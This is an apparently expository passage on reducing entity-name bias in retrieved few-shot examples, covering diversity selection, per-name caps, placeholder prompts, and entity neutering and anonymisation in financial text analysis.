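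They propose diversifying only when the retrieved texts contain too few distinct items. Their measure, the Vendi score, is 1 if all the texts are identical and k if all k are unrelated. For Keller's query, A and B count as about 1.2 distinct examples, and A and C as about 1.8. The rule switches to MMR when the score is lower than the number of separate facts needed to answer the question. On HotpotQA, the rule achieved 91 per cent of the gain available to a system that was given the pool's level of repetition.

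The rule does not transfer directly to solved examples. A query like Keller's may need only one good example, and the rule never diversifies when only one is required. It would leave A and B in the prompt because it compares the examples only with each other and so cannot detect that both have the wrong structure.

### Training on mixed prompts

An operator who can change the model's weights can use variety in training. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four models on prompts that already contained solved examples, so that the models would learn both the task and how to use examples. The tasks were translation, database queries and commands to a digital assistant. The researchers compared three ways to fill the training prompts:

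- **Random examples.** The models learned the task but gained little from a closely related example, even when the prompt contained one.
- **Similar examples.** The models used related examples well but were often weaker when the prompt had none.
- **A mixture.** Some prompts contained only random examples, some only similar ones, and some a single similar example among random ones. A few also contained a paraphrase of the query with its correct answer. These models did well, or close to the best, at every level of similarity.

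Malu and colleagues also measured "blind copying". They put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt and shuffled the answers, so that each example had another example's answer. A model that follows the most similar example would give the answer now attached to the paraphrase. The closer its output was to one of the other answers, the higher its copying score. Models trained on mixed prompts scored lower than those trained on similar examples.

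This result is narrower than it may seem because the test does not count following the most similar example as blind copying, even when a model labels Keller's sale founder_of because example A is the closest match. The mixed training taught models to ignore unrelated examples and may have increased their reliance on similar ones. Training against entity-name bias would probably need prompts in which the closest example shares the query's names but has a different label. The shuffled prompts were a deliberate stress test, so they do not show how often models copy in ordinary use.

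### Capping examples per name

MMR and DPPs combine every difference between two texts into one number, so they can select texts that differ in ways that do not matter. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, found a case of this in document retrieval. For 210 controversial questions, they added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection a language model drew on. They compared MMR with a fixed quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral.

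The table shows the average stance of the model's answers, from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour), when the added documents made up about 19 per cent of the relevant material.

| Selection of five documents | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Random choice from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | +0.197 | −0.148 |
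| Quota by stance | +0.153 | +0.038 |

MMR included slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, yet its answers leaned further towards the added side. Two documents can use different arguments and words and still support the same position. The quota's advantage was statistically clear only for opposing documents. The quota could also search the top 50 results when a stance was missing, while MMR had only the top 20. The comparison still suggests that a system should directly control whatever property it is meant to balance.

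For entity-name bias, that means the names and the labels. A direct rule would cap the number of examples for each name and balance the labels within each name:

1. Rank the pool as usual and keep the best 20 or so candidates.
2. List the names in each candidate, and treat different forms of a name as one.
3. Go down the ranking and add each example unless one of its names has reached the cap.
4. If a name can appear more than once, give its next place to an example with a label that the name does not yet have.
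5. If the candidates run out before the prompt is full, raise the cap by one and repeat.

With a cap of one and room for two examples, the rule takes A, skips B and takes C. MMR with λ = 0.5 gives the same result but depends on a similarity penalty. With a cap of two and room for three, the rule takes A, B and C, so Keller and Ostwind appear with two different labels and C provides an example of a sale. With a cap of two and room for only two, it takes A and B, so the cap needs to be well below the number of examples the prompt can hold.

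This rule needs a reliable way to find names, which the masker from a masked search can provide. The labels are already in the pool, so the rule does not need a classifier like the one Yang and colleagues trained to detect stance. For tasks without a fixed set of labels, an operator could instead balance the query skeletons or lists of operations that structural search uses.

A cap can also remove the best example. If the pool contained "Keller gave up Ostwind in March", with the right label, a cap of one would exclude it whenever A ranked higher. Balancing the labels might not keep it either, because B also has a label that A lacks and could be chosen instead. A cap of zero for the names in the query would remove A and B, but also every useful example about Keller. A cap of zero therefore suits pools where examples with the query's names usually have the wrong label. An operator can check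 this on labelled queries.

None of these studies tests such a cap, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The nearest comparison is Yang and colleagues' quota, which balanced documents but did not limit names. A fair test would compare the cap with top-k selection and MMR on the same labelled queries. It should also include a control that replaces the same number of examples with lower-ranked ones chosen without regard to names. If the control does equally well, the benefit comes from a more varied prompt rather than from the cap on names.

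## Replacing names inside the prompt

The remedies so far change which examples go into the prompt but leave the names in them unchanged. Placeholder prompts replace those names with placeholders, so the model never receives them.

### How a placeholder prompt works

The basic method has four steps:

1. Retrieve the examples.
2. Replace every name in the examples and the query with a placeholder such as PERSON_1, and record each replacement in a table.
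3. Run the model on the altered prompt.
4. Use the table to put the original names back into the output.

Replacing the names changes the system's answer from M(R(q), q) to M(R(q)′, q′), where a prime marks a text with its names replaced. The search is unchanged, so examples A and B are still in Keller's prompt with the wrong labels. To change which examples are selected, an operator must also mask the names before the search.

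Keller's label, former_owner_of, contains no name, so there is nothing to restore in the last step. If the question were who used to own Ostwind, the model would answer PERSON_1, and the system would use the table to change that back to Keller. Restoration fails if the model writes a placeholder that is not in the table, so the system should check for this before returning an answer.

### The causal intervention

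The best-known version comes from Wang and colleagues' study with the Bill Gates example. It starts from a causal diagram of the text X, the entities E and the label Y. Arrows run from both the text and the entities to the label, because the model uses both. The text and the entities are also linked, since a writer chooses words with particular people in mind, or chooses people to suit the words. The direction of that link cannot be determined from statistics alone.

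To remove the influence of the particular names, one can average the model's prediction over many possible entities:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, E) P(E)

The sum runs over the entities E, and do(X) means that the text stays fixed while the entities vary as they do in general. Suppose that a model gives "founder" a probability of 0.90 for Gates and Microsoft, but 0.15 for each of two other pairs in the same sentence. If the three pairs are equally likely, the average is 0.40. With "visitor" as the only other option, the answer changes to "visitor". (These figures are invented.)

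Wang and colleagues do not calculate this average. They argue that it is easier to act on the input, because later layers of the network cannot use a cue that never enters it. Their prompt defines each placeholder by a set of similar entities:

1. Replace the name with a placeholder.
2. Ask a language model for two entities similar to the original.
3. Define the placeholder as any of the three, in shuffled order.
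4. Put the definition before the altered text and question.

For Keller, the definitions might be "PERSON_1 can be any of Novak, Keller and Reed" and "COMPANY_1 can be any of Ostwind, Lumen and Sato Foods". The lists show the model what kind of thing each placeholder is, but not which one. Shuffling the lists prevents the model from matching Keller with Ostwind by position.

The researchers tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on texts that contradicted what it was likely to remember. For relation extraction, they put each pair of entities in a sentence that stated a different relation from the original. For reading comprehension, they replaced the correct answer in the passage with a random entity of the same type, and the model had to give the new answer. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

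They measured accuracy and the memorisation ratio, which is the number of old answers divided by the total number of old and correctly updated answers. A model that gives the old answer to 20 questions and the new one to 60 has a ratio of 25 per cent. Without task instructions, the placeholder prompt raised the share of exact answers in reading comprehension by 20.5 points over the best competing prompt. In relation extraction, it reduced the memorisation ratio by 17.6 points.

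The definitions were essential to good performance. When the researchers left them out, the memorisation ratio in relation extraction fell to zero, but the F1 score also fell, from 71.8 to 37.9 per cent. When they removed only the original name from each list, the prompt still outperformed the ordinary one, so the similar entities supplied much of the useful information. Without the shuffling, the memorisation ratio rose considerably.

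These prompts contained no solved examples, so the results show that placeholders can weaken associations from training, but not whether they stop a model from copying an example's label. The texts were also built to conflict with the model's memory, which makes the benefit larger than it would be on ordinary text. A model has little memory to suppress for names as obscure as Keller and Ostwind, and it would have to guess if asked for similar entities. A type such as PERSON or COMPANY is probably enough to define each placeholder, since Peng and colleagues found that most of the useful information in names was their type.

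### Gains from training

Wang and colleagues also report gains of 5.7 points in relation extraction and 9.1 points in reading comprehension, but with a different method that requires access to the model's weights, and on two older models, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. During training, the method replaces the embedding of each token in a name with a random point in the region between that embedding and its three nearest neighbours. After training, it uses the centre of that region.

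The relation-extraction results, in F1 per cent, include a comparison with plain masking.

| Treatment of names | Ordinary test | Test with replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Neutral tokens | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Points between similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 |

Neutral tokens made the model's scores on original and renamed queries almost equal, but only by lowering the score on the original queries. An operator who measures only the gap between the two scores could mistake this for success.

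### Generic and numbered placeholders

Replacing both Keller and Brandt with the same generic token removes the distinction between them for the model, just as it does for the retriever in a masked search. Giving each name its own numbered placeholder preserves the distinction.

Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, compared generic and numbered placeholders on a set of questions to US presidents and their answers. The task was to classify each answer as clear, ambivalent or a clear refusal. The generic version replaced every person's name with the same token. In the numbered version, "John Smith" in the question and "John" in the answer both became PERSON_1, while "Mary Johnson" became PERSON_2. The researchers hoped that numbering would let a model keep track of each person without relying on what it knew about them.

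Neither version improved the average F1 score across the three classes, which was 0.585 with the original names, 0.570 with the generic token and 0.566 with numbered tokens. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and scores for the same treatment varied by about as much as these averages differ, so their order could be due to chance.

Sage and Greco fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the altered text, so the model could learn during training how to treat the tokens, whereas a prompted model has to work out their meaning from the prompt. Sage and Greco also replaced only people's names, leaving places and organisations as clues. Their result is a reason not to expect much from numbering in general, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the question names one of several people, as Keller's does.

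Numbering can merge two people into one. Software that matches names by spelling might treat "Anna Keller" and "Tom Keller" as the same person, which would turn "Anna Keller sold Ostwind to Tom Keller" into a sale by PERSON_1 to PERSON_1. One person can also get two numbers, for example when a text calls her "Keller" in one place and "the Ostwind founder's daughter Anna" in another. An operator can find many of the wrongly merged names by searching for relations that have the same placeholder on both sides.

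### Numbering across several examples

With retrieved examples, the operator must also decide whether a placeholder's number means the same thing throughout the prompt. Suppose the retriever returns A, B and C for Keller's query, which becomes "PERSON_1 sold her last shares in COMPANY_1 to PERSON_2". The table shows A and C numbered in three ways.

| Numbering | Example A | Example C |
|---|---|---|
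| Shared across the prompt | PERSON_1 founded COMPANY_1 in 1998 | PERSON_3 sold his stake in COMPANY_2 to a rival |
| Restarted in each text | PERSON_1 founded COMPANY_1 in 1998 | PERSON_1 sold his stake in COMPANY_1 to a rival |
| Different in every text | PERSON_3 founded COMPANY_2 in 1998 | PERSON_4 sold his stake in COMPANY_3 to a rival |

Shared numbering looks the most natural. It removes associations from training but leaves the copying effect intact, because it preserves the matches between the examples and the query. Example A still shares two placeholders with the query and C shares none, just as with the original names.

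Restarting the numbers gives every example the same two placeholders as the query, so the match no longer favours A over C. But repeating the placeholders can also mislead the model. Across the examples, PERSON_1 now founded, runs and sold COMPANY_1, and the model may treat these as facts about one person. It could then answer founder_of because the prompt appears to state that the seller was also the founder.

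Using different numbers in every text avoids both problems and seems the safest choice for a task like Keller's. The placeholders still share the word PERSON, but all the examples share it equally. However, the model can no longer use facts about the same entity from another example. If answering the query requires knowing that Ostwind is a subsidiary of Lumen, and only an example contains that fact, the example and the query must use the same numbers.

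Another option is to replace the names with other ordinary names, using a new set for each text. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes swapping entities to hide which real events a text describes, and acknowledges that this distorts the meaning somewhat. Stand-in names keep the sentences natural, but Goodarzi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of name can also affect accuracy. No published experiment seems to compare these schemes in prompts with retrieved examples.

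### Names replaced by numbers

Models can still do some tasks when every name is replaced with a meaningless label. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) tested models on predicting events from lists of dated facts. A prompt might list the Super Bowl champion for each past year and end with an unfinished entry for 2023. One version of the prompts used names, and the other replaced every team, event and relation with an arbitrary number.

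For GPT-J, the share of queries whose top-ranked answer was correct differed by only about 0.4 percentage points on average between the two versions. With numbers alone, a larger model, GPT-NeoX, was right 32.4 per cent of the time on one set of political events, compared with 24.3 per cent for always choosing the most frequent past answer and 22.8 per cent for choosing the most recent. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the dates and tended to fall further when they shuffled the facts, so the model was using their order.

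Each number always stands for the same entity, so the repetition survives. That repetition is the evidence in this experiment, since a team that won before may win again, but in Keller's prompt it would cause the error. If 17 stood for Keller and 42 for Ostwind throughout, example A would still match the query exactly. The experiment shows that a model can work without the meaning of names, but it gives no reason to think that numbers prevent copying.

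The answer also had to appear among the listed facts, which favours a method based on repetition. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 18.6 per cent with names and 16.2 per cent with numbers on the one dataset tested. Removing the names may lower performance more in models with more world knowledge.

### Entity neutering in finance

Finance researchers have a strong reason to hide company names. When they ask a model whether an old news story was good for a company's shares, the answer may draw on training data about what the shares did next. They call this look-ahead bias. A placeholder may not hide the company, because other details can identify it. For example, "COMPANY_1 unveiled a new iPhone" clearly refers to Apple.

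William Mullins and his co-authors therefore proposed entity neutering, which rewrites the whole text:

1. A language model masks the words that relate to the company.
2. It paraphrases the rest.
3. A second, independent model tries to name the company.
4. If it succeeds, the process repeats.

They applied this to more than 500,000 financial news articles, after which ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than chance. For articles whose company the models could not identify, the sentiment they found in the original and rewritten versions agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, and sentiment from either version predicted share returns about equally well.

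Hiding a company's name can even improve a model's judgment. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) compared trading strategies based on original and anonymised headlines. It describes a "distraction effect", in which the model's general knowledge about a company interferes with its reading of the news. Unlike look-ahead bias, this effect can also occur with stories published after the model's training ended. It is close to entity-name bias, since changing only the company changes how the model reads the headline.

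Rewriting is riskier for a task like Keller's. A paraphrase could turn "sold her last shares" into "reduced her holding", which would change the correct label from former_owner_of to owner_of. The check in step 3 would not catch this, because it tests only whether the company is recognisable. An operator using this method would need a second check that the label still fits.

### Clues left in the text

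*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026), a survey of language models used for trading, describes evidence that models rebuilt masked company names and dates from small clues. This is consistent with the results of neutering, which removes clues until a model fails to recognise the company. But another model, perhaps a newer one, might still recognise it. The survey also covers FinCAD, which leaves the text alone and subtracts what the prompt makes the model recall. FinCAD reduced inflated returns in the period covered by training by up to 67.1 per cent.

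Before hiding names, it helps to check whether recall is a problem. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimate how likely it is that a model saw each prompt during training. If the model's forecasts are more accurate for the prompts it probably saw, recall is improving them.

Leftover clues matter for private companies like Ostwind too, because they can link an example to the query. Example B mentions Bremen. If the query also mentioned Bremen, the word would remain in both after the names were replaced, and the model could still treat B as the closest match. Listing the rare words that the altered query shares with each altered example will reveal most such links.

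### Lost background knowledge

The more thoroughly a system hides names, the more useful information it may remove. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a sign of deeper trouble at a retailer near bankruptcy, but may reflect careful cost control at a profitable technology company. After anonymisation, both announcements can become the same sentence.

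To measure this loss, they had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade within a year. The calls and the later downgrades came after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Scores from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than scores from the placeholder or neutered versions. When a regression included both an original and an anonymised score, the anonymised score added nothing statistically significant.

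Wu and colleagues then restored one kind of information at a time. Restoring numbers, company names or people's names recovered much more of the lost accuracy than restoring places did, though no single kind recovered all of it. They also asked the model to quote the evidence for its judgments. About 41 per cent of the loss arose because the model cited different evidence or none, and the other 59 per cent because it interpreted the same passage differently once the names and numbers were removed.

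This seems to conflict with the more than 90 per cent agreement that Mullins reports. Both findings can be true if the few texts whose reading changes are the most informative. The neutering study treats the difference between original and anonymised results as an upper limit on look-ahead bias, while Wu and colleagues show that it can reflect lost information even when no later outcome was available to memorise.

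They offer a way to find the texts most affected, without knowing the outcomes. If R is the standardised score from the original text and A the score from the anonymised one, then

A = ρR + u

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores across all texts and u is the part of A that R does not explain. The size of u is the "anonymisation gap". With ρ = 0.8 and R = 1.5, the expected A is 1.2, so an actual A of 0.4 gives a gap of 0.8. Anonymised scores predicted downgrades less well for texts with larger gaps.

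In a system with entity-name bias, a large gap could instead mean that hiding the name corrected the answer. The gap is useful for choosing which cases a person should read, but it cannot show which version is right. Predicting a downgrade also differs from Keller's task, because a company's identity is legitimate evidence about its finances, while Keller's identity has no bearing on whether the sentence describes a sale.

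Unfamiliar names may make reasoning harder even when the answer stays the same. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced entities in documents and found lower performance on questions about them, including some whose correct answers had not changed, which it calls a familiarity bias. A drop in accuracy after adding placeholders may therefore come from unfamiliar text as well as from missing facts. Giving the model a short description of each entity would help distinguish the two. If "COMPANY_1, a struggling retailer" restores the accuracy, the placeholder had removed a fact the model needed.

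### Instructions on how to use the examples

The easiest remedy is to leave the names in place and tell the model how to treat them. A system could add this instruction before Keller's examples: "Each example is a separate case. Use the examples to learn what the labels mean, and choose the label from the wording of the new sentence." If the numbering restarts in each example, the instruction could also state that PERSON_1 is a different person each time.

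Results for related instructions are mixed. Wang and colleagues compared their placeholders with prompts that told GPT-3.5 to rely on the supplied text. The best of these usually presented the text as a statement by someone called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion. Compared with a plain prompt, this raised the share of exact answers in reading comprehension by 18.7 to 21.5 points, but the F1 score in relation extraction by only 0.6 to 4.7 points. In finance, the studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that telling a model to ignore later knowledge did not stop it from recalling that knowledge.

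These instructions concern the model's memory rather than its use of solved examples. Insight-to-Solve and STRATA, described earlier, are more relevant because both include guidance on using an example. But each also changes which examples or solutions the model receives, so neither result shows the effect of the guidance alone.

An instruction can also make the model give too little weight to all its examples, including C, which has the right label for Keller's query. An operator can detect this by running the four-version test of shared names and structure with the original prompt, with the instruction added, with placeholders numbered differently in every text, and with both changes. A successful remedy should reduce errors when the example has the same names as the query but a different structure, without increasing them when the structure is the same.
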